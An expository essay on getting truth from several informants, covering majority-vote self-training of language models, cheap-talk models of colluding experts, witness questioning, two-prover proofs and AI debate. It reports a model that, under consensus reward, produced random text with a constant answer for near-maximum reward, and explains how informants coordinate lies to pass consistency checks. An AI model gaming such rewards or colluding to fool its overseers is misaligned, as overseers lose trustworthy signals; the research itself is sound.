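*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qiu and colleagues' difference of log-probabilities to set how strongly to train each model. Several models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. An answer that already helps predict the reference leads to a smaller update. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three mathematics benchmarks. But the last model has read the other answers, so an answer may predict the reference only because the last model copied it.

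A simpler approach is to have one model answer each question many times and train it to give its most common answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this with a mathematics model, using 32 attempts per problem. On two of three training sets, it did about as well on new problems as a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse. By the end it was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, and earning nearly the maximum reward because all its attempts agreed.

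This is the uninformative equilibrium in which everyone says yes. A mutual-information score would have given these answers zero, because an answer that is always the same provides no information about the other answers.

Training can succeed early on even though the most common answer is often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows that wrong answers can largely cancel out, because each training step combines the adjustments from many questions. Adjustments from correct labels tend to point in a common direction, while those from wrong labels usually point in unrelated ones. In one model's first batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined adjustment still favoured the correct answer on 82% of those questions.

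Wilson and colleagues then reversed up to 30% of the correct labels at random, which left the direction of training unchanged. Reversing the same share by a single rule, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, ruined that direction. They conclude that training on majority answers can work when a model's mistakes are specific to individual questions, but should fail when many questions share a mistake, such as a widely held misconception.

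The developer can't tell from the votes which of these situations he is in. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the error from taking too few samples from the error that remains when the model's most common answer is wrong. Sampling more reduces the first error, but they note that the second generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

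## One decision-maker and several self-interested experts

Scoring rules have little influence on informants such as lobbyists, who care mostly about what the judge decides. Economists study this situation with models of *cheap talk*, in which experts send messages that the judge can't check and that affect the experts only through his decision. The judge can't commit in advance to how he will respond, so after hearing the experts he does whatever looks best to him.

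A single biased expert can often convey some of what they know, but not all of it. Suppose a council must decide how much to spend on roads. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Alice, an engineer, knows what it is but wants the council to spend 10 more. If the council believed her figures, she would add 10, and if it subtracted 10, she would add 20. But she can honestly say whether the right amount is above or below 30. The council then spends 65 or 15, the middle of the range she has named. If the right amount is exactly 30, Alice wants 40, which is equally far from both. If the right amount is lower, she prefers 15, and if it is higher, she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie.

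Crawford and Sobel proved in 1982 that a biased expert can't convey more than rough statements of this kind. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) explains that the expert can only report which of a limited number of ranges the truth falls in, and that she can convey more when her interests are closer to the judge's. If Alice wanted the council to spend 25 more than the right amount, she couldn't convey anything. There is also always an uninformative equilibrium, in which the judge ignores the expert.

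### Punishing contradictory reports

With two experts, the judge can respond to a contradiction by doing something they both dislike. Suppose the council must choose between a large bridge, a small bridge and postponing the decision. Its payoffs depend on future traffic, which is equally likely to be heavy or light:

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Large bridge | 10 | −10 |
| Small bridge | −10 | 10 |
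| Postpone | 4 | 4 |

The council does best to postpone if it thinks the chance of heavy traffic is between 30% and 70%. Alice and Bob know what the traffic will be, but they want the work. Each values a large bridge at 10, a small one at 5 and postponement at 0, whatever the traffic. If the council asked only Alice, she would always say "heavy", so the council would learn nothing and postpone.

Now the council asks Alice and Bob at the same time. It acts on their reports if they match and postpones if they don't. If Bob is honest, Alice gets 5 for honesty when traffic will be light and 10 when it will be heavy. She gets 0 for lying in either case, because the council postpones. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium.

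But Alice and Bob could also agree to say "heavy" when traffic will be light. Each would then get 10 instead of 5. Neither would gain by backing out alone, because the threat that keeps each of them honest when the other is honest also deters each from abandoning a shared lie. The lie works only while the council trusts matching reports. If it knew the engineers always said "heavy", it would postpone.

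The experts must also believe that the council will carry out its threat. Suppose engineers occasionally make honest mistakes, and Alice and Bob make them equally often. Contradictory reports then cancel out and leave the council's estimate of the chance of heavy traffic at 50%, so it does want to postpone. But if the chance was 80% to begin with, contradictory reports leave it at 80%, and the council would rather build the large bridge. Alice foresees this, so she says "heavy" whatever she knows. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) studies judges who can't commit to a decision in advance. A judge who could commit to a decision that hurts everyone whenever the experts disagree could get the truth much more easily.

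The threat is weaker when the engineers make more mistakes, even if the council is willing to carry it out. If both engineers are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time. When Alice thinks traffic will be light, she expects 3.4 from honesty and 3.2 from lying. If they are right only 75% of the time, she expects 3.1 from honesty and 3.8 from lying. She now does better by lying because an honest report is more likely to lead to postponement and a lie is more likely to match a mistake by Bob.

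### Experts with similar and opposite biases

On a continuous scale, an expert can exaggerate slightly. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the council to spend 10 more on roads than the right amount, which is 60. The council can ask them at the same time and believe the lower figure. If Bob says 60, Alice can't raise the spending by naming a higher figure, and she doesn't want to lower it. Krishna and Morgan described this equilibrium, but Battaglini points out that the experts could agree to say 70, and neither would then want to back out. The equilibrium also fails if experts sometimes make mistakes. If Alice says 64 and Bob says 60, either could be wrong, so the council should choose something in between, which gives Alice a reason to exaggerate. Battaglini proves that, on a single scale, even very rare mistakes of this kind rule out an equilibrium in which both experts report truthfully.

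Asking the experts in turn makes matters worse when they have similar biases. If Alice exaggerates first, Bob can hear her figure and go along with it without the two having to plan the lie. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that a judge who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn never gains from hearing both if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if they are biased in opposite directions. He still doesn't learn everything in the second case, though he may if the experts can also rebut each other in a longer debate.

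This result doesn't apply to experts who always want opposite decisions. Suppose the council must approve or reject a project, Alice always wants approval and Bob always wants rejection. If the project is bad and Bob says so, Alice could lie and call it good. To keep her honest, the council must approve no more often when she says "good" and he says "bad" than when both say "bad". If the project is good and Alice says so, Bob could lie and produce the same pair of reports. To keep him honest, the council must approve at least as often after that pair as when both say "good". The council therefore can't approve more often when both say "good" than when both say "bad".

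This is a special case of a theorem in *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)*, by Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2022). It holds for any rule that turns the two reports into a decision. Krishna and Morgan's experts can do better because they share some of the judge's interests. For example, an engineer who wants 10 more for roads still doesn't want the council to spend 100 when 20 is enough.

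Valsecchi also describes a 1993 model by Austen-Smith in which experts are imperfectly informed. Asking them in turn revealed more than asking them at the same time, and it made little difference whether their biases were similar or opposed. The advantage of opposed experts therefore depends partly on how much they know.

### Asking each expert a different question

Battaglini's main result concerns decisions with more than one dimension. Suppose the council must set budgets for roads and schools, and the right amounts are 60 and 40. Alice wants to move 10 from roads to schools, so she would like 50 and 50. Bob wants 10 more for each, so he would like 70 and 50. Each judges a budget by its squared distance from their preferred one.

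Both are biased about roads and about schools, but Alice wants the same total as the council, and Bob wants the same difference between the two budgets. The council should therefore ask Alice for the total and Bob for how much more roads should get than schools. If they answer 100 and 20, roads need 60 and schools 40. If Alice said 110 instead, the budgets would be 65 and 45. That is further from what she wants, because the extra 5 for roads hurts her more than the extra 5 for schools helps. Bob has no reason to misstate the difference either.

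The council never compares two answers to the same question, so the answers can't contradict each other and the council doesn't need a threat. The method also still works when mistakes are rare, and Battaglini shows that it resists collusion if experts judge outcomes by squared distance. For example, Alice and Bob would both prefer budgets of 60 and 50 to the right ones. To get them, Alice would have to report a total of 110 and Bob a difference of 10. But if Bob reported a difference of 10, Alice could report the true total and get 55 and 45, which she likes better. Bob would be similarly tempted to report the true difference.

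The council must know the direction of each expert's bias, and the biases must not lie along the same line. If Bob wanted to move money from schools to roads, he and Alice would both be honest about the total but biased about the difference. The two reports can also imply an impossible budget. If Alice reported a total of 30 and Bob a difference of 50, schools would get −10, and the council would have to decide how to interpret the reports.

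Blurred observations are harder to handle than rare mistakes. If both experts see the right budgets only approximately, the council would like to average their views on each question. But once it listens to Alice about the difference, she has a reason to misreport it. According to Valsecchi, Battaglini proved in 2004 that this kind of noise rules out full revelation, however many experts or dimensions there are. Ambrus and Lu showed in 2014 that experts with imperfect information can still come arbitrarily close to full revelation if the range of possible states is large enough.

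### Agreement on a poor test

Experts may also be able to choose what they find out. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) consider two experts with the same interests who each choose a test, see its result privately and report to the judge. The judge knows which tests they chose. If both choose the same test, their results always match, so contradictory reports prove that at least one expert lied, but don't show which.

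In the bridge example, suppose Alice and Bob don't know the future traffic but can carry out a survey. They choose one that predicts heavy traffic whenever traffic will be heavy, but also in 43% of cases where it will be light. When they both report "heavy", the chance of heavy traffic is 70%, just enough for the council to build the large bridge. The threat of postponement keeps them honest about the result. On average, each expert gets 8.6, compared with 7.5 from a perfectly accurate survey. The council gets 5.7, which is more than the 4 it would get without advice but much less than the 10 it would get from a perfectly accurate survey.

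The match shows the council that the experts are reporting the survey honestly, but it doesn't make the survey better. Bob's report adds no evidence about the traffic. If the council treated the reports as independent, it would put the chance of heavy traffic at 84%. Atakan and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which experts with the same interests do as well as if they could choose any test and bind themselves to report its result truthfully. The judge can benefit from comparing their reports only when the experts benefit too.

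### When experts can talk beforehand

Lying often takes effort. A manager who wants to make a project look better may have to take staff off other work to produce misleading figures. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) studies yes/no decisions in which bigger lies take more effort. The experts know the truth and can discuss their plans beforehand, but they can't make binding agreements. He looks for a procedure in which everyone tells the truth, so nobody wastes effort on lying, and no group of experts can agree on a lie that its members would want to stick to.

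Asking the experts at the same time never meets all these conditions. Experts with similar biases can agree on a lie, as Alice and Bob could with the bridge. Two experts with opposite biases can't both be honest in every case, and with more than two, those on the same side can collude. Asking experts with similar biases in turn fails too, because each can support the previous speaker's lie. Vaccari considers simple procedures in which each expert speaks once, and the only one that works is hearing experts with opposite biases in turn and in public.

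Suppose a director should approve a project if it will make money. Alice gains 3 if he approves it, Bob gains 3 if he rejects it, and each loses 1 for every million by which they misstate its value. Alice speaks first. If she predicts a loss, the director rejects the project. If she predicts a profit, he approves it unless Bob then predicts a loss of at least 3 million.

If the project will make 1 million, Bob would have to misstate its value by 4 million to stop it, which costs more than he would gain. If it will lose 1 million, Alice could claim a profit of 1 million at a cost of 2. But Bob would then find it worthwhile to predict a loss of 3 million, also at a cost of 2, and the director would reject the project. Alice would gain nothing by lying, so she tells the truth, and Bob never needs to exaggerate. If they reported at the same time, Bob wouldn't know whether Alice had lied, so to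 be safe he would have to exaggerate every small loss.

This depends on lying making an expert worse off. If it didn't, Bob would predict a loss of 3 million for every project. The result is consistent with Battaglini's because a director with a single yes/no decision can't ask each expert about a different dimension. Talking beforehand isn't always harmful. Valsecchi describes a 2002 model by Wolinsky in which many experts share a bias and each has a small part of the evidence. By letting the experts talk only within separate groups, the judge learns more than they would like to reveal.

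Competition is more powerful when experts can prove what they say. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) summarises a 1986 model by Milgrom and Roberts in which experts can make vague statements but not false ones. Alice could say that the project will make or lose up to 5 million, but she couldn't claim a profit if it will make a loss. A sceptical director assumes the worst that her statement allows, so Alice does better to be precise whenever the truth is better than that.

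Competition can sometimes reveal the facts even if the director isn't sceptical. If he is too optimistic, Bob gains by proving that the project will lose money, and if he is too pessimistic, Alice gains by proving that it won't. The experts don't need to agree, because proof from one of them outweighs unproven claims from any number of others. But this works only if at least one expert who has the proof wants the director to know the truth.

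### Laboratory tests

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea with 492 participants in Taiwan. Senders knew which of four states was the true one: left or right, combined with up or down. They sent recommendations to a receiver, who chose one of four actions. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The results are for the last 30 of 50 rounds:

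| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interest on a dimension sometimes depends on the other sender | 39% | 48% |
| Shared interest on a dimension in every state | 45% | 73% |

A second sender helped in both versions, but much more when it was obvious what each sender could be trusted about. When Lai and colleagues then let each sender in the harder version report on only one dimension, receivers' accuracy rose from 48% to 84%. In another version, they removed one of the four states, so that the two messages could point to a state that didn't exist. The share of rounds in which the messages and action all matched the true state fell from 84% to 50%. Receivers who got an impossible combination tended not to respond in the way that would have deterred lying.

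People also tend to trust experts too much. In earlier experiments with one sender, senders told the truth more often than theory predicts. *Cheap talk games with two-senders and different modes of communication* (2021) reports that this excess honesty became insignificant with two senders, whether they spoke at the same time or in turn, but that receivers still trusted them too much.

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, gave participants a much harder task, in which the receiver had to find one correct point among 129,600. When each sender was unbiased on one of the two issues, receivers chose the exact point just under a quarter of the time and were often close. When both senders were biased on both issues, as in the budget example, receivers no longer did this well, although full revelation is still possible in theory. Senders exaggerated in the direction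 of their own interests in every version. Receivers erred by treating the two issues separately.

The budget example shows what such a receiver misses. Suppose Alice recommends 45 for roads and 55 for schools, while Bob recommends 75 and 55. They agree about schools, but both are exaggerating, and the right amount is 40. However far each of them exaggerates in their preferred direction, Alice's figures still add up to 100 and Bob's still differ by 20. A council that knows their biases can therefore recover the right budgets, 60 for roads and 40 for schools. It can tell from the gap of 30 between their figures for roads that it should take 15 off the figure they agree on for schools.

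Vespa and Wilson suggest framing the questions so that each expert is unbiased on one of them. The council would then ask for the total of the two budgets and the difference between them, instead of asking for each budget, and it wouldn't have to correct anyone's exaggerations.

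## Questioning human witnesses separately

In the longer version of the Book of Daniel that Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include, two elders accuse a married woman named Susanna of meeting a young man in her garden. The elders are respected judges and their stories match, so the assembly condemns her to death. Daniel then separates the two men and asks each which tree he saw the couple under. One says a mastic tree and the other says an evergreen oak. The assembly decides they made the story up and puts them to death instead.

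The elders had agreed on their accusation beforehand, so the assembly learned nothing from hearing it from both of them. But they hadn't agreed on a tree, so each had to invent one. Separating them stopped the second elder from repeating what the first had said. Formal tests with two provers also require this separation.

Suppose the garden has five kinds of tree, and each elder picks one at random. Their answers will differ 80% of the time. Suppose also that an honest witness names the right tree 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the other four at random. Two honest witnesses will differ 19% of the time. Different answers are therefore about four times as likely if the witnesses are lying as if they are honest.

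This works only because an honest witness would probably remember the tree. If honest witnesses named the right one only 40% of the time, they would differ 75% of the time, nearly as often as the liars. Daniel would then have learned almost nothing from a disagreement, and he might have condemned two honest men who knew little about trees. The question would also have been less useful if one huge oak had stood out in the garden, because both elders might have named it without planning to.

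### Rehearsed stories

Liars who expect questions can make their stories match, yet many people who judge testimony treat consistency as a sign of honesty. *How Dutch legal professionals assess statement credibility* (2026) reports a survey of 79 legal professionals in which 66% named consistency among the criteria they use.

*Partners in crime* (Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson, 2003) compared 10 pairs of people who had a true alibi with 10 pairs who had invented one, questioning each person twice. Liars matched their partners' accounts more closely than truth-tellers did. Across the two interviews, individual liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent, but truth-tellers added more new details.

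Granhag and his colleagues had predicted this with their "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Liars try to repeat the story they prepared, while truth-tellers try to remember what happened, and people remember somewhat different things each time they recall an event. Two people at the same dinner will also have noticed different things.

*Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of lying by groups and found that truthful groups tend to rely on memory and tell everything, because they expect to be believed. Lying groups prepare answers together and keep them short and vague, which leaves less room for contradiction. A terrorist training manual that police in Manchester found in 2000 similarly tells members to practise answers to expected questions and to keep to the cover story even if an interrogator shows them evidence against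 it.

If liars rehearse their answers, a difference between witnesses can become evidence of honesty instead of lying. If the elders had agreed to say "mastic" and each remembered to do so 98% of the time, they would have given different answers only about 4% of the time. Honest witnesses would still have differed 19% of the time, making them almost five times as likely as the elders to give different answers.

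Liars who have rehearsed only the main points may be unprepared for questions about unimportant details, but honest witnesses may not know the answers either. In *Partners under pressure*, Sakrisvold, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2017) found that asking about less noticeable details made truthful pairs much less consistent and lying pairs only somewhat less so. Overall, the lying pairs were again considerably more consistent.

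Honest people sometimes prepare too. Most research on how groups prepare relies on what people say about it afterwards. In her thesis, *Come lie with me* (2022), Sakrisvold instead observed pairs talking before their interviews. As expected, the liars wanted to establish a simple, consistent story, but the truth-tellers also wanted to establish a story. A judge therefore can't assume that a well-prepared pair is lying.

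### Questions that liars did not expect

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested a modern version of Daniel's question in *Outsmarting the Liars*. Some pairs of participants had lunch together in a restaurant, while others had to pretend that they had. All the pairs had a chance to prepare before an interviewer questioned each person alone.

The interviewer began with ordinary questions, such as what the two had done in the restaurant. Later questions were about time and space, such as who had finished eating first and where the closest other diners had sat. The interviewer also asked each person to sketch the restaurant's layout. The researchers established afterwards that the questions about space and the request for a sketch had surprised the interviewees.

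Overlap between partners' answers to the expected questions distinguished liars from truth-tellers no better than chance. With the unexpected questions, it correctly classified up to 80% of pairs, because liars' sketches and answers to spatial questions were less alike than truth-tellers'. For comparison, people who only watch or listen to someone identify truths and lies correctly about 54% of the time on average.

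An 80% success rate can still lead to many false accusations. Suppose the method is right about 80% of lying pairs and 80% of truthful ones, and an investigator uses it on 100 pairs, of whom 10 are lying. It will correctly identify 8 of the lying pairs but wrongly classify 18 truthful pairs as lying, so fewer than a third of the pairs it picks out will be liars.

In a later article with the same main title, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues explain why a sketch can be harder to fake than a description. A liar can mention a table without saying where it stood, but has to put it somewhere in a drawing. Liars can also say they don't remember, which looks suspicious if the question is about a central part of the event but reasonable if it is about something few people would notice.

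Other experiments have produced similar results with children and with people describing their plans. Vernham and colleagues put the classification rates in studies of this kind at roughly 60% to 100%. In one of these studies, truth-tellers were more consistent than liars even on expected questions, so surprise wasn't necessary to tell them apart. Unexpected questions also don't always help with people interviewed about their own plans. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* compared people who planned to install a virus on a computer with people who planned to install presentation software. The liars' answers were no less plausible or detailed than the truth-tellers'. That study didn't compare one informant's account with another's, so it doesn't directly contradict the restaurant result.

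### Comparing accounts with each other and with evidence

*What does consistency reveal about credibility* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It reports the difference in consistency between truth-tellers and liars in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The last column below converts each difference into the chance that a randomly chosen truthful person or group would be more consistent than a randomly chosen lying one, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

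| What the researchers compared | How much more consistent truth-tellers were | Chance that the truthful one is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's statements at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and other evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The figure for groups is too uncertain to show whether truthful groups are more consistent than lying ones. One likely reason is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. Liars can look more consistent than honest people on questions they have rehearsed and less consistent on unexpected ones, so an average across both kinds is a poor guide to either. The results for one person's repeated statements are clearer and strongly favour the view that liars are as consistent as truth-tellers.

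Comparing a statement with evidence is much more effective, but the judge needs some evidence to compare it with. Even one piece can help if interviewers don't reveal it too early. Suppose the police have camera footage of a suspect's car being driven on Sunday. If they ask whether anyone drove it that day before mentioning the footage, an innocent driver has little reason to deny it, whereas a guilty one may deny it and contradict the footage. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues that Vrij and colleagues describe, interviewers trained in this technique judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained interviewers.

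Vernham and colleagues report an experiment with groups of three in which the technique made liars less consistent with one another as well as with the evidence. Suspects who don't know what the police have found can't easily agree in advance on how to explain it, so each has to improvise alone.

### Cross-examination in court

In courtroom cross-examination, a lawyer usually questions one witness for the other side and looks for weaknesses in that witness's own account, rather than asking two witnesses the same unexpected question. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) explains that lawyers use cross-examination to obtain helpful admissions and discredit unhelpful evidence. Most of the questions are leading, meaning they suggest the answer the lawyer wants. They may also be confusing, and many imply that the witness is mistaken or lying.

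In an early experiment, Turtle and Wells (1988) showed a film of a staged child abduction to adults and to children aged 8 and 12. The next day, they asked each person ten ordinary questions and ten in the style of cross-examination. All three age groups were less accurate on the cross-examination questions. But Turtle and Wells didn't publish details of the questions, so it is hard to know how closely the cross-examination resembled that in a real court.

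Zajac and Hayne (2003) based their questions on court transcripts. They took children aged 5 and 6 on a surprise trip to a police station and interviewed them about it six weeks later. The interview included four yes/no questions, such as whether the child had tried on handcuffs. Eight months later, the children watched a recording of their interview, and a second interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, correct or not. The interviewer might suggest, for example, that somebody had told the child to give that answer.

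Under this questioning, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to change a correct answer as a wrong one. Their final accuracy was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing, even among children who had originally answered every question correctly. A judge who saw one of these children change an answer would therefore have learned nothing about whether the original answer was right.

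Children aged 9 and 10 made fewer changes and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers. If 90 out of 100 answers are correct at first and witnesses change 43% of those, about 51 remain correct. Even if the witnesses also correct all ten of their mistakes, accuracy falls from 90% to 61%. Witnesses can therefore become less accurate even when they are more likely to correct a mistake than to change a correct answer.

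Other experiments suggest that the children gave in to pressure when an adult challenged them and had not simply forgotten the truth. O'Neill and Zajac (2012) asked some children the original questions again instead of cross-examining them. Their accuracy also fell, but cross-examination caused a drop several times larger. In another experiment, a different adult repeated the original questions a week after the cross-examination, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level.

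Adults aren't immune either. Valentine and Maras reported in 2011 that truthful adult witnesses also changed correct answers under cross-examination.

The experiments give good reason to reject many lawyers' belief that cross-examination shouldn't trouble an honest witness, particularly when the witness is a child. They do less to undermine these lawyers' view that it is the main way to bring out the truth, because most of them involve only witnesses who are trying to tell the truth. They show how often honest witnesses change their answers, but a judge also needs to know how often liars do. If liars changed their answers much more often, a change would still be evidence of lying, although many honest witnesses would be wrongly disbelieved.

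Some researchers have begun to include false accounts. *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016) studied 65 children aged 6 to 11. A parent had coached about half of them to lie about games they had played together. The paper also describes an experiment by Crossman and others on false beliefs. An interviewer questioned children aged 3 to 5 repeatedly and suggestively about a harmless event, and three months later experienced trial lawyers examined and cross-examined 12 of them. In many cases, children who had formed false beliefs became accurate under cross-examination. The overall improvement was not statistically significant, but with only 12 children the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

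The scripted interviews also differ from trials because the interviewer challenged every answer, whereas a lawyer can concentrate on points that documents or other witnesses give some reason to doubt. The lawyer can then present that kind of evidence, which distinguishes liars from truth-tellers much better than consistency alone. But the experiments were short and took place in familiar rooms at the children's schools. Real cross-examination can last for hours, in front of strangers and sometimes the accused, so its effect on an honest child could be worse.

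Experiments that measure only the witness's accuracy also don't show how cross-examination affects the verdict. Jurors hear both the original account and the challenge to it, and they may realise that a frightened child is agreeing with a lawyer just to end the questioning. They may also learn that a confident witness had a poor view. But if they take every change of answer as an admission, cross-examination could mislead them even when the witness remembers the event accurately. To find out whether it helps jurors more often than it misleads them, researchers would have to compare the verdicts of jurors who have and haven't heard the cross-examination, using both honest and lying witnesses.

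### When a difference suggests a lie

A difference between two witnesses suggests lying if liars are more likely than honest people to differ on that point. The questioner therefore needs to ask about something that both witnesses would have noticed and remembered if their story were true, but that they are unlikely to have discussed beforehand. He must also consider what each could have seen. Two people facing each other across a restaurant table have different views of the room, so they may honestly draw different parts of it.

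An omission is much weaker evidence of error than a contradiction. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes a study in which Gilbert and Fisher compared what people said about the same event on two occasions. Details that appeared both times were 95% accurate. Those people left out the second time were 93% accurate, and those they added were 87% accurate. Only 49% of contradictory details were accurate. The study compared accounts by the same person, not by different witnesses, but it shows that a story can change considerably while nearly everything in it remains true.

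People seem to make part of this distinction themselves. Sakrisvold gave participants pairs of written statements and found that they trusted contradictory pairs less than consistent ones, but did not trust pairs less merely for having few details in common. However, honest people sometimes contradict each other by mistake.

Asking several questions helps to distinguish an occasional mistake from an invented story. Suppose an interviewer has ten questions as good as Daniel's, and honest pairs differ on each one 19% of the time, while lying pairs differ 80% of the time. If mistakes on different questions are unrelated, an honest pair will differ on five or more only about once in 40 times, and a lying pair more than 99% of the time. But mistakes are often related. A witness who was drunk, or who has confused one dinner with another, may get most of the answers wrong without lying. An honest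 pair should also differ on about two of the ten questions, so a perfect match may mean that the witnesses knew the questions in advance.

Even a clear contradiction doesn't show which witness is lying. The elders both claimed to have seen the same thing, so their conflicting answers discredited the accusation they shared. But if one had been honest and the other had never been in the garden, they would probably have named different trees too. Daniel would then have had to find out which tree, if either, was visible from where each man said he had stood.

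## Two provers who cannot communicate, and cross-examination in AI debate

Daniel had to guess how often honest witnesses would name different trees. Computer scientists have found ways to question separated informants without making such a guess, because honest informants can always give matching answers and liars sometimes can't, however well they prepare.

These methods are *interactive proofs*. The judge, whom computer scientists call the verifier, has ordinary computing power and can make random choices. He questions one or more *provers*, informants who have unlimited computing power but may lie. They want him to accept a mathematical claim. Honest provers can convince him if the claim is true, but no provers can convince him of a false claim, except with a small probability. This limit holds whatever strategy the provers use, so the judge doesn't need to assume anything about their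 motives or beliefs.

### What one prover can establish

The formula x + y + xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5. Alice claims that they add up to 6.

The judge asks Alice to leave x open and add up the values for y = 0 and y = 1. The correct result is 3x + 1, which is 1 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1. These add up to 5 again, so Alice has to invent something else, such as 4x + 1. The judge picks a random number for x, say 10, and asks her to defend 41, the value her expression gives, when the true value is 31. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so Alice is almost certain to be left with another false claim, this time about a formula with one fewer input. The judge does the same with y, then calculates a single value of the original formula and compares it with hers.

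This saves no work with two inputs, but with 100 inputs the formula has about 10³⁰ values, and the judge still needs only 100 rounds and one calculation. If he picks each number from a million possibilities and no input appears squared or to a higher power, a liar has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping detection.

Computer scientists extended this method to show that one prover can establish the answer to any question in *PSPACE*. This class contains the yes/no questions that a computer can settle, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. One prover can't establish the answer to any question outside this class.

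### The clause–variable test

Two separated provers can do more. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that two such provers can establish any claim in NEXP. NEXP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer could check step by step, though the proof may be exponentially long. A question of 100 symbols might need a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols. NEXP contains all of PSPACE and is thought to contain much more.

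*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) describes a simple test that shows how separating provers helps. The test uses a long list of conditions, called *clauses*, on a set of switches (the variables). Each clause gives a position for each of three switches and is met if at least one switch is in its given position, for example "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 30 is on". Two provers, Alice and Bob, say they know a setting of all the switches that meets every clause. They can plan together beforehand but can't talk once the questions begin.

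The judge picks a clause at random and asks Alice how its three switches are set. He then picks one of the three at random and asks Bob how that switch is set, without telling him the clause. He accepts if Alice's answers satisfy the clause and Bob's answer matches hers. If Alice and Bob share a setting that satisfies every clause, they can always pass by answering from it.

Suppose instead that every possible setting breaks at least 12% of the clauses. Bob hears only the name of a switch, so his plan amounts to a position for every switch, which is itself a complete setting. When the judge picks one of the clauses that this setting breaks, Alice has two options. She can give the same positions as Bob's plan, in which case she breaks the clause and the judge sees it. Or she can change at least one position, and then there is at least a one in three chance that the judge has asked Bob about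 that switch. Each round therefore catches them with probability at least

0.12 × 1/3 = 0.04.

Over 100 rounds with fresh random choices, the provers escape detection with probability at most 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. This holds even if they talk between rounds because, as Babai and colleagues point out for a similar test, the limit applies to each round whatever happened before it. Asking all 100 pairs of questions at once is riskier because each prover can adapt every answer to the whole list. The chance of escape still falls exponentially with the number of questions, but the guaranteed rate of decline is much slower.

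If Alice and Bob can talk during a round, they always pass. Alice picks any three positions that meet the clause and tells Bob what to say. A single prover who hears both questions can do the same.

The judge never sees the whole setting, but he can read the clause and check Alice's answers against it. He must also check that her answers match Bob's, because otherwise she could satisfy each clause separately without having one setting that satisfies them all. Checking only for a match wouldn't be enough, since Alice and Bob could say that every switch is off and pass every time, as in the uninformative equilibria of peer prediction. With both checks, they can't cheat by planning their answers in advance, because a plan that passed every possible question would be a real solution.

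The test depends on every setting breaking many clauses when the claim is false. If the best setting broke only one clause in a million, a round might catch the provers only once in three million times. Håstad's *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* shows that any problem whose solutions are easy to check can be turned into a list of clauses where either some setting breaks none or every setting breaks at least 12%. This gap can be brought as close to 12.5% as desired but can't be larger, because a random setting breaks a clause with three different switches only one time in eight.

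If the list is of ordinary length, the judge can ask for the whole setting and check it. For questions in NEXP, the list can be exponentially long, so he can work out any one clause but can't read them all. Babai and colleagues make the provers express their solution as a polynomial. Different polynomials of this kind disagree at most points, as Alice's two lines do, so a lie creates enough errors for random questions to find.

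They attribute the second prover's extra power to commitment. A single prover can let each answer depend on the earlier questions. With two, the judge can put all his questions to the first, then repeat a random one to the second, who hasn't heard the others. The provers can pass reliably only if their answers were fixed in advance. The questions also have to be related. Aaronson and colleagues prove that if the judge picks each prover's question independently, several provers can establish only what one could in a short exchange, although the messages may be shorter. In the clause–variable test, a switch picked independently from thousands would almost never appear in Alice's clause, so the judge could rarely compare the two provers' answers.

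### Replacing random questions with an opponent

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a form of debate in which an opponent decides where the judge should look. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play this zero-sum game against each other. In a first test with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

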